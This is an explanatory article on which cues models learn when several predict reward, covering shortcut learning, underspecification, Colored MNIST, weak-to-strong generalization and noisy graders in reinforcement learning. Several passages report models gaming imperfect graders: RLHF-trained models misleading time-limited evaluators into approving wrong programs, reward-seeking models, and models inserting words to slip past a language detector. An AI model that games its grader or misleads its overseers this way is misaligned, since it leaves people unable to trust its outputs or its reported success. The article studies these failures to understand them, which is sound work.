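# When two cues predict reward, which one does a model learn?

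## What the reward leaves undecided

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by reward. The model writes an answer, a *grader* scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, a set of automatic tests or another model. High-scoring answers usually have more than one property in common. For example, correct answers and long answers both tend to score well, and in some training data they are largely the same answers.

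A *cue* is any property of an input or output that a model could use to predict reward. The *intended feature* is the cue developers want the model to follow, such as correctness. An *oversight artifact* is a cue, such as length, that predicts reward only because of how graders judge. As long as the two go together, a model earns the same reward whichever it follows, so developers can't tell from its scores which one it has learned. They find out when the two cues favor different outputs, which may not happen until after release. Researchers have studied what makes a model more likely to learn one cue than the other, at first mostly in image classifiers and more recently in language models.

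### How training works

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. In *supervised training*, developers give it examples with known answers, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from those labels. *Gradient descent* then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, adjusts the parameters accordingly, and repeats this with the next batch of examples. Training can favor any change that lowers the loss. If every cat in the photographs is on a sofa and no dog is, becoming more sensitive to either sofas or cats lowers the loss.

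Language models first go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model can continue text but is poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which a pretrained model from Meta completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then drifts into executive orders and plant breeders' rights. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it usually starts with questions paired with good answers. By the time fine-tuning starts, pretraining has already made some properties of text easy for the model to use.

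Collecting a human score for every answer would be slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more in 2026. So developers often train a second network, a *reward model*, to score answers in place of people. Human judges compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model learns, by supervised training, to give that answer the higher score. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores, so it depends only on the difference between them. Any feature that distinguishes the preferred answers from the others can affect the score.

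*Reinforcement learning* uses the score to train the model, which researchers call a *policy* at this stage because it defines a probability for every possible answer to each prompt. The algorithm samples answers from the policy, obtains a reward for each, and adjusts the parameters so that answers with better-than-expected rewards become more probable and the rest less so. Most versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. When the reward model is built from people's judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer or a set of tests. Either way, the reward is typically one number for the entire answer and doesn't show which property of the answer earned it.

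### One assistant, two rules

Suppose an assistant is trained to answer factual questions, and its reward is an overseer's approval. For each training question, the assistant either works through the problem and gives a long, correct answer, or guesses and gives a short, wrong one. The overseer reads each answer, approving the long, correct ones and rejecting the short, wrong ones. Training includes no short, correct answers and no long, wrong ones.

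| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | In training; the overseer approves | Conflict case; absent from training |
| **Incorrect** | Conflict case; absent from training | In training; the overseer rejects |

The assistant might have learned either of two rules, "give the correct answer" or "give the long answer". Both pick the same answer to every training question, so both earn full reward. More questions of the same sort would not help us tell them apart, and neither would a more careful overseer, since there are no mistakes to correct. The rules pick different answers only when the choice is between a short correct answer and a long wrong one. These answers belong in the two empty cells of the grid and are called *conflict cases*. We can tell which rule the assistant follows only from these cases.

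*Reliance* is how often a model follows one cue rather than the other when the two conflict. Suppose the developers write 200 test questions in which length and correctness conflict, and the assistant gives the long wrong answer to 150 of them and the short correct answer to 50. Its reliance on length is 75 percent. An assistant that followed only correctness would score 0 percent, and one that followed only length would score 100 percent, even though the two performed identically in training.

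Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use a version of this measure for classifiers. They spread test points evenly over all combinations of two cues, measure how closely the classifier's decisions match each cue separately, and subtract one score from the other. As long as the classifier doesn't tend to choose the opposite of what either cue indicates, the points where the cues agree add the same amount to both scores and cancel, so the difference comes from the points where the cues conflict. They then compare this difference with that of the statistically best classifier. The comparison matters when the cues are imperfect, because the best possible prediction may use both.

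In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so a long wrong answer may appear halfway through training even if none did at the start. If the overseer notices the error and rejects the answer, the length rule loses some reward. If the overseer misses the error and accepts the answer, the correctness rule is at a disadvantage. If no such answer ever appears, the two rules earn equal reward throughout training.

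### Where the question comes from

Developers usually check a trained model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. This doesn't help with the assistant, because its held-out data have the same two empty cells. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem with a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task using shape, position or even the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, so it did very well on new pictures of the same kind but was reduced to guessing once the objects could appear anywhere.

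Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a *shortcut*. It works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from them. They describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours on the walls of a maze but were smelling the paint. A related term is *spurious correlation*, a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but breaks in settings people care about. Hermann and colleagues note that researchers use "spurious" and "shortcut" more or less interchangeably, though "spurious" tends to refer to accidents of a badly built data set and "shortcut" to cues that a model picks up easily.

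In one real case, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because hospitals differ in how many of their patients have it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites this case alongside a standard one from reinforcement learning, in which an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin.

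D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the tie between rules *underspecification*, meaning that a training procedure can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained models several times with the same data and method, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the initial parameters and other chance elements of training). Held-out performance stayed the same, but the models behaved differently on tests built to probe particular weaknesses, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports the same problem in reward models. Reward models that perform alike on familiar data can give very different rewards when used to train a policy, because the policy's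 answers differ from those the reward models learned from.

### A tie, or one cue ahead

Underspecification describes the assistant's situation exactly, but two cues can differ in how well they predict the reward. *Predictivity* is the share of training cases in which a cue agrees with the reward. For example, the training cases might be 1,000 answers, each with the overseer's verdict.

In a tie, both cues agree with all 1,000 verdicts, so following either one earns the same reward. Which cue the model learns then depends on other factors, such as the network's design, what it learned in pretraining, and perhaps the random seed.

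The intended feature can also predict reward better than the unintended one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers are conflict cases, either short and correct or long and wrong, and the overseer judges them all by correctness. Correctness then matches every verdict, while length matches only 900. Following length earns less reward, so training discourages it. But the model may still rely on length, because Hermann and colleagues found that a network can favour the less predictive of two cues if that cue is easy enough to extract.

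The artifact can also predict the reward better than the intended cue does. Suppose that in the same 100 conflict cases, the overseer is misled by length and decides 70 by length and 30 by correctness. Length then agrees with 970 verdicts and correctness with 930. A model that learns to predict this overseer perfectly must take length into account, and better optimisation only makes it do so more faithfully. D'Amour and colleagues call such failures *structural*, to separate them from underspecified ones. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the best predictor on those data had to use the ink, even though a patient no doctor has examined has no ink on their skin.

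In the two ordinary cells the cues agree, so each verdict counts for or against both equally. Any lead of one cue over the other therefore comes from the conflict cases. The overseer in the last example is right 93 percent of the time, which is good by most standards, but length still predicts its verdicts better than correctness does. Length matches 970 verdicts and correctness matches 930, a difference of 40, because the verdicts in the conflict cases match length 70 times and correctness 30 times.

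### Why judgments favour the artifact

Conflict cases are also the ones people find hard to judge, because a long wrong answer looks like a good one and finding the mistake takes knowledge or time that the overseer may lack. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw just the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Most participants knew little about the subjects and had to rely mainly on the text, much like an overseer who grades answers beyond their own expertise.

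*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three things: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the training reward, which is a simple approximation of that person's judgment. For the programming task, a pilot study showed that human evaluators mostly checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Passing those two tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness, which meant passing all of the benchmark's tests (34 per problem on average). Verdicts from different evaluators correlated at 0.63, so the two easy tests predicted a human verdict almost as well as another human did.

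The gap between 0.59 and 0.49 is moderate, and the programming evaluators were only ten students, but the training results are consistent with it. After reinforcement learning, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators accepted 47.9 percent of wrong programs, up from 29.6 percent before training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose, which suggests that the model could learn the task and that the problem was the reward.

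Giving the judges more time may well help, but it was not enough in the same study's question-answering task. One reward model was trained to imitate evaluators who had worked without a time limit, and training against it still raised approval by 6 points with hardly any gain in correctness. A reward model only approximates the people it imitates, and it can reward qualities they do not value. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with human judges on pairs of answers altered to differ in style, and the two disagreed most over vagueness and jargon.

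No other cue can predict reward better than the grader's verdict. The rule "write whatever this grader will approve" fits all 1,000 of the overseer's decisions, including the mistakes. Højmark and colleagues call models *reward-seeking* when their beliefs about the grader guide what they do.

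## How noise in each cue changes which one is learned

Even when length predicts an overseer's verdicts better than correctness does, correctness may still match most of them, so a model that ignored it would usually lose useful information. The best weight for each cue depends on how often it mispredicts the verdict and whether the two cues mispredict on the same examples.

### The best use of two noisy cues

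Suppose a label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and a cue matches the label with probability p, called the cue's predictivity. Without the cue, the odds of "yes" are 1 to 1. If the cue indicates "yes", the odds become p to (1 − p), so a cue with p = 0.75 makes them 3 to 1.

Now add a second cue that is *independent given the label*, meaning that an error in one cue makes an error in the other neither more nor less likely. The odds from the two cues then multiply. Adding is easier than multiplying, so statisticians take logarithms, and each cue gets the weight

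ln(p / (1 − p))

with a plus sign if it points to "yes" and a minus sign if it points to "no". The sum is the log-odds of "yes", and the best guess is "yes" whenever the sum is above zero. A cue that is right half the time gets a weight of 0. The weight grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a cue that is never wrong outweighs everything else.

This has a slightly surprising consequence when there are only two cues. In a conflict case the larger weight wins, however small the difference. If one cue is right 76 percent of the time and the other 75 percent, the best predictor follows the 76 percent cue in every single conflict case, and its reliance on that cue is 100 percent. The weaker cue only affects how confident the prediction is. (With three cues this is no longer true, because two weak ones can together outweigh a strong one.)

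### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built what has become a standard test of this situation from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape agrees with its label 75 percent of the time. Next they coloured each image red or green to match its label, with deliberate mismatches in 20 percent of one training set and 10 percent of the other, so colour agrees with the label about 85 percent of the time on average. In the test set they reversed the link, so colour was wrong 90 percent of the time.

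Shape gets a weight of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 and colour gets ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. When the two cues agree, their weights add up to 2.83, giving a 94 percent chance that both are right. When they conflict, colour's weight is larger by 0.64, giving colour a 65 percent chance of being right, so the best predictor follows colour in every conflict. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and calculates the predictor with the lowest squared error. On a scale from −1 to 1, its output is 0.89 when the cues agree and 0.31 in colour's favour when they conflict, which are the same 94 and 65 percent probabilities on a different scale.

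Going by colour is statistically sound here, because a rule that put colour first would get 85 percent of the training labels right, while one that put shape first would get 75 percent. In the experiment, an ordinarily trained network scored 87.4 percent in training and 17.1 percent in the test, while a network that saw the images only in grey scored 73.0 percent in the test. The 87.4 percent is slightly more than any rule based on shape and colour could achieve, so the network had presumably memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test score implies that it followed colour in roughly nine out of ten cases where the two cues conflicted, assuming it could read the digits correctly.

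Kamath and colleagues also worked through the opposite case, in which shape is wrong only 10 percent of the time and colour 20 to 25 percent. The best predictor then follows shape whenever the cues conflict, as developers would want, but colour still affects its output, which is 0.94 when the cues agree and only 0.45 when they don't. When the link between colour and label reverses, this predictor's loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28, while a predictor that uses shape alone stays at 0.18. Reward models give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, so even if correctness outweighs length in a reward model, a policy may still be able to raise its score a little by writing more.

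Arjovsky and colleagues designed the task to test a remedy, which penalises a model for using cues whose relation to the label changes from one training set to the other, as colour's does. Their method reached 66.9 percent accuracy in the test but lowered training accuracy to 70.8 percent. It needs training sets in which the artifact's reliability differs, and even then it can do worse than ordinary training. Kamath and colleagues showed this for the linear version that people use in practice, which has a loss of 0.38 after the reversal when shape is the better cue.

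### Random and systematic errors

The model learned colour rather than shape because colour carried information about which labels had been flipped. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped some of the labels before choosing the colours, and they based the colours on the labels after flipping. The shape of the digit carried no information about the flips.

Suppose instead that colour were matched to the digit 85 percent of the time, and a quarter of the labels were flipped afterwards. The flips would then weaken both cues. Shape would still agree with 75 percent of labels, but colour would agree with only 67.5 percent, and a network that already used shape would gain nothing from colour. The labels are equally noisy in both versions, so the difference comes from whether something in the input predicts which labels are wrong.

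Overseers' mistakes differ in the same way. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors *random* if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if it also depends on something else, such as a keyword in the answer. Suppose an overseer judges 500 correct and 500 wrong answers and makes 100 mistakes. In the random version, it misjudges a tenth of the correct answers and a tenth of the wrong ones, regardless of their other features. In the systematic version, it approves all 100 long wrong answers and judges everything else correctly.

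| Answers | Number | Approved, random errors | Approved, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 400 | 360 | 400 |
| Correct and short | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Wrong and long | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong and short | 400 | 40 | 0 |

The next table shows how many of the 1,000 verdicts three simple rules would predict.

| Rule | Matches, random errors | Matches, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
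| Approve if correct | 900 | 900 |
| Approve if long | 740 | 900 |
| Approve if correct or long | 820 | 1,000 |

When the overseer's errors are random, no rule predicts its verdicts better than correctness. A large model might memorise some of the 100 mistaken verdicts, but this wouldn't help it predict new ones. When the errors are systematic, length alone predicts the verdicts as well as correctness does, and a rule that uses both predicts every verdict. The overseer is 90 percent accurate in both versions, so developers would have to check which answers the overseer misjudged to tell them apart.

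Random errors do shrink the lead of the better cue. If errors hit a fraction e of verdicts at random, a cue that agrees with correctness a fraction p of the time agrees with the verdicts a fraction 1/2 + (p − 1/2)(1 − 2e) of the time. Without errors, correctness would match all 1,000 verdicts and length would match 800. With 10 percent random errors, they match 900 and 740, so the lead falls from 200 to 160. Length can't overtake correctness unless the overseer is wrong more than half the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, extends this to graders that wrongly accept and wrongly reject at different rates. The training signal shrinks by a factor of 1 minus the sum of the two rates, which is 0.8 in the example, where both rates are 10 percent.

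Hiring more overseers helps with random errors, because different overseers make them on different answers and a majority vote removes most of them. It helps much less with mistakes the overseers share. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Whether an error is systematic also depends on the model learning from it. If the overseer's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can't detect, they are effectively random for that model, but a more capable model may find the pattern.

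### Students of a weaker supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) reports the best-known experiments on learning from a flawed supervisor. The models are old by now, but the design is still useful. To imitate people supervising a model more capable than themselves, the researchers trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on these labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model (the "student") could learn to do the task or to predict the small model's answers, mistakes included. Only the second would fit the labels perfectly.

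They measure the *performance gap recovered*, which is the student's improvement over its supervisor divided by the improvement it would have made if trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 percent and a student trained on correct labels 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the gap.

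Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors and sometimes more than 40 percent with stronger ones. When training a reward model for ChatGPT, they usually recovered about 10 percent and almost never more than 20, which is discouraging because this task was the closest to real oversight.

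The students copied some of their supervisor's mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right, which would be unlikely if they had learned only the task. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling, but finding that point requires correct labels. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least with limited data.

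The student copied the supervisor less when an added training term rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even when they disagreed with the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this term raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It did not help in every case, and sometimes it made the results worse.

An appendix to the same paper comes closest to the overseer example, because it compares different kinds of error at the same error rate. In one experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers on a frozen model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features. The student, trained on the supervisor's labels, could use all of them, so it could reproduce every mistake, and it hardly improved on its supervisor. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's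 labels with correct ones, which they flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

They also tried flipping the labels of the longest prompts. These systematic errors can be predicted from length alone, and students fitted them much faster than they fitted the mistakes of a real weak model. When labels were flipped at random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. In the most extreme version, every prompt included a sentence giving the supervisor's answer, which made it trivial to copy. Students then recovered 0.2 percent of the gap on average, compared with about 20 percent on the original tasks, and the confidence term raised this only to 4.6 percent.

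This makes the encouraging main results harder to apply to human overseers. A small model's mistakes may be unusually hard to copy, whereas people's mistakes could be easy to copy for a model trained on a great deal of human writing, a problem Burns and colleagues also raise. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), a later theoretical paper, separates the student's error due to noisy labels from its error due to spurious correlations. In its analysis, the student picks up less from the supervisor's spurious features when the two models represent those features differently. That would fit the earlier results, since a supervisor's mistakes should also be harder to copy for a student with a very different representation.

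### When the model produces its own examples

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the labels were fixed before training. In reinforcement learning, a policy can write more of the answers that the grader misjudges, so the rate of systematic errors can change during training, while the rate of random errors stays the same whatever the policy does.

Egashira and colleagues tested this with sums of several decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. With a perfect grader, the models went from about 20 percent correct to about 90 percent. When the grader randomly rejected correct answers or accepted wrong ones, at rates of 20 or 50 percent, the models learned more slowly but reached similar accuracy.

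Rejecting correct answers *systematically* also did surprisingly little lasting damage. In one run, the grader rejected everything written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that got past the language detector. Both could then improve at arithmetic.

Systematically accepting wrong answers was worse. One grader accepted any answer close enough to the true one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all the model's wrong answers. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and the model stopped improving. The researchers then halved the range of accepted answers, so that it covered only numbers on one side of the truth. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet training ended worse, especially for OLMo. Error rates measured before training would therefore have ranked the two graders in the wrong order. The researchers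 suggest that the one-sided grader pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating.

These errors were artificial and the task was simple, and Egashira and colleagues note that real graders may have several faults at once. Gupta and Joshi survey a wider range of cases and similarly conclude that an error's effect depends mostly on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. In one study they discuss, programming tests that accepted wrong programs raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed and the errors did not spread over 800 steps. The errors were systematic, but the policy apparently never learned to exploit them.

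Random errors can do more than slow learning. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 percent. In another study, reversing the rewards of just 10 percent of individual answers lowered the score by 3 to 4.7 points. Random errors can also lower the final result when training time is limited, or when a penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

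Results from Qwen models may also overstate how well models in general tolerate noisy rewards, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model. Random rewards raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark in pretraining, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first 60 percent of their text. If a model can improve this much with no useful signal, its tolerance of a noisy signal is weak evidence about other models.

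### What theory predicts about trained networks

The log-odds weights describe the best possible predictor, but a trained network may learn a different one. Several theoretical papers have studied which predictor is learned, using models simple enough to analyse exactly. Their conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions, especially on how the artifact is related to the label.

*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) assumes the same arrangement as Colored MNIST. The label equals the intended feature (which the paper calls the core feature) plus random noise, and the artifact equals the *noisy* label plus further noise. The quantities are continuous, so the noise is measured by variance instead of error rate. If the first noise (core) has variance a and the second (artifact) has variance b, the best predictor gives the core feature a share b / (a + b) of the weight. When the core noise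 has twice the standard deviation of the artifact noise, its variance is four times as large, and the core feature gets a fifth of the weight.

Ye and colleagues then asked whether the core feature is still usable inside the network after training. One can test this by retraining only the last layer, on data in which the artifact is useless. They proved that if the core noise is smaller than the artifact's, the error after retraining approaches at most 1 + a/b times the best achievable error. This is never more than double the best achievable error, and is close to it when the core noise is small. If the core noise is larger, the error can be many times the optimum, because the network has kept too little of the core feature to recover it cleanly. The proofs assume a two-layer network without nonlinearities, unlimited data, infinitely small training steps and a reasonably strong core signal.

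Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with real image networks. In the Waterbirds data set, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background (water or land) doesn't match the type of bird in 5 percent of the training images. They compared a pretrained network before and after training on these images, retraining the last layer each time. With clean labels, training raised accuracy by 1.8 points on the group of images where accuracy was lowest. With 10 percent label noise, training lowered that accuracy by 5.5 points, and it was already harmful at 6 percent noise, just above the background's 5 percent error rate. Training on noisy labels had evidently damaged useful information about birds in the pretrained network. Freezing some of the pretrained features before training prevented most of the damage, raising accuracy at the highest noise level from 87.6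 to 92.4 percent.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that the label depends only on the core feature plus random noise. The artifact is correlated with the core feature but carries no information about the noise. This is like the overseer with random errors, and a perfect learner should ignore the artifact. Ordinary linear regression does so on average when there is enough data.

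But developers almost always use some *regularisation*, a preference for simpler or smaller solutions. A common form, ridge regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the artifact is almost identical to another feature. Putting a weight of 1 on either feature alone adds 1 unit of penalty, while putting 0.5 on each adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and gives nearly the same predictions. The penalty therefore favours splitting the weight between them, even though the artifact adds no information.

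Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the best held-out performance lies in a range where reliance on the artifact is positive and still increases with the penalty. Developers who tune the penalty in the usual way will therefore accept some reliance without noticing. Noisier labels usually call for a larger penalty, so random label errors may indirectly increase reliance on an artifact, even though they never make it the better cue.

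The result assumes linear regression on normally distributed data, but the researchers extended part of it to networks with a fixed random first layer and far more parameters than training examples. Such a network behaves like a regularised linear model even without an explicit penalty. In their experiments, a small two-layer network trained on coloured digits and on pictures of boats and trucks still relied on the artifact when the penalty was close to zero.

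*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) uses "noise" to mean variation in the feature itself, not how often the feature disagrees with the label. Its analysis treats each image as the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and random variation. A feature's *noise-to-signal ratio* is the amount of variation in it divided by its size, so a feature that appears more consistently in the input has a lower ratio. A large patch of one exact colour has a low ratio, while a digit that people write in many ways has a high one.

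Yang and colleagues proved that early in training, the core feature contributes at most about √2 times the spurious feature's ratio divided by the core feature's ratio to the network's output on typical examples. If the spurious ratio is a tenth of the core ratio, this limit is about 0.14, with labels of 1 and −1. The theorem covers a wide two-layer network with plenty of data, balanced classes, features that don't overlap and very few conflict cases. It applies when the network has learned about as much as a linear model could. The researchers argue that the network then keeps relying on the spurious feature, because it already gets most examples right and has little left to gain from them.

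In their theorem, the core feature appears in every example of its class, so it is perfectly predictive. Shape is also perfectly predictive in their version of Colored MNIST, which has five classes of two digits each and no flipped labels. Colour matched the class in 99.5 percent of training images. By the log-odds calculation, shape should win whenever the two cues conflict, because it is never wrong. But a network trained in the ordinary way had 0 percent accuracy on the worst group of conflict cases, which suggests that a cue's availability can override its predictivity.

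## Why a network trained from scratch learns the easier cue first

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model learned colour over shape even though colour was the noisier cue, probably because colour was more available. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract a cue, given the form it takes in the input. Its effect is easiest to see in networks trained from scratch, which start from random parameters.

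### Cues of adjustable size

It is hard to change how available a cue is in photographs without changing how well it predicts the label, so Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set the two separately. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at μ when the label is +1 and at −μ when it is −1. A larger μ makes the number's sign a more reliable cue to the label. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

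The network doesn't receive the two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers, x, computed as

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where z_s and z_c are the hidden shortcut and core numbers, and w_s and w_c are fixed random directions of length 1. The multipliers α_s and α_c are the *amplifications*. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input but leaves it wrong exactly as often as before. A second control, *nesting* (η), is the number of random nonlinear layers that a cue passes through before it enters the sum. The network can still recover a nested cue, but it has to undo more layers to do so.

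Hermann and colleagues usually set the correlation between the two numbers within a class to 0.6. With predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, the best rule then gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. They define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best rule's reliance on it.

They trained networks on 3,200 examples, with core predictivity fixed at 0.9, and tested them on an evenly spaced grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers. The standard network had eight layers of 128 units. When the two cues were equally predictive, it favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, it favoured the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. This happened with a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio (α_s/α_c) of 64, the setting they used to compare network designs. Deeper networks were more biased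 on the same data.

The bias also depended on nonlinearity. Most networks pass each unit's value through a nonlinear function, commonly the *ReLU*, which replaces negative values with zero. Without such functions, a network of any depth can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. These linear networks had little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When both cues were amplified equally but the core feature was more deeply nested, networks favoured the shortcut.

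Few real cues differ in size by a factor of 64, but a much smaller ratio was enough in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and used their colours to show the two hidden numbers, with the circle as the shortcut. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, from scratch. When the cues were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if the circle was less predictive.

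They also tested networks on photographs from Waterbirds. The bird matched the label in 99 percent of training images, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflict cases fell much further than it would have for the best possible predictor. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, covered parts of the background or removed the background's colour. These changes did not alter how predictive either cue was, so the results are good evidence that availability has its own effect in realistic images.

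### Earlier evidence of a simplicity bias

Researchers had seen networks learn the easier cue before, though they measured ease differently. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images of objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They first trained a linear classifier to predict each property from the upper layers of networks with random parameters. Colour was the easiest to predict, followed by shape and then texture.

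They then trained the networks on labels that two of these properties predicted equally well. Colour was still easier to read from the networks than shape, and shape was still easier to read than texture. The less readable of the two properties was sometimes harder to read than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label. So a network's design can favour one cue before the network has seen any data.

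In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 ones and zeros. One cue was a weighted sum of some of the inputs, and the other required an *XOR*, which is true when two inputs differ. XOR is a classic hard case for neural networks because neither input alone predicts the result. The XOR cue matched the label 90 percent of the time. In some cases, the easier weighted-sum cue was less predictive but still suppressed the XOR cue.

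*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact definition of an easy cue. A cue is easier when a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the two classes as well as possible using that cue alone. If all positive numbers belong to one class and all negative numbers to the other, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four cuts. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of ordinary training to find the rule with the simpler boundary.

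To measure how much the networks relied on each cue, Shah and colleagues shuffled one cue at a time among the test examples, which made it useless for predicting the label. The networks did no better than guessing when the simplest cue was shuffled, but shuffling all the complex cues at once had essentially no effect, even though each of them predicted the label perfectly. The same happened with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a car or truck at the bottom. In some artificial data, they also made the simple cue uninformative in a tenth of the examples, so a rule using only that cue could be at most 95 percent accurate. The networks still relied on it exclusively and did worse on ordinary held-out data as a result.

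A cue's size and simplicity are different properties, since a large cue can require a more complicated boundary than a small one. Both affect how fast a network learns the cue, and there is a fairly complete theory of learning speed for some kinds of network.

### How size becomes speed

The effect of a cue's size is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each cue by a learned weight and adds the results. If a cue becomes twice as large, the gradient on its weight doubles, so each training step changes the weight twice as much. Each unit of weight also has twice the effect on the output, so the output changes four times as fast. In general, the speed grows with the square of the cue's size.

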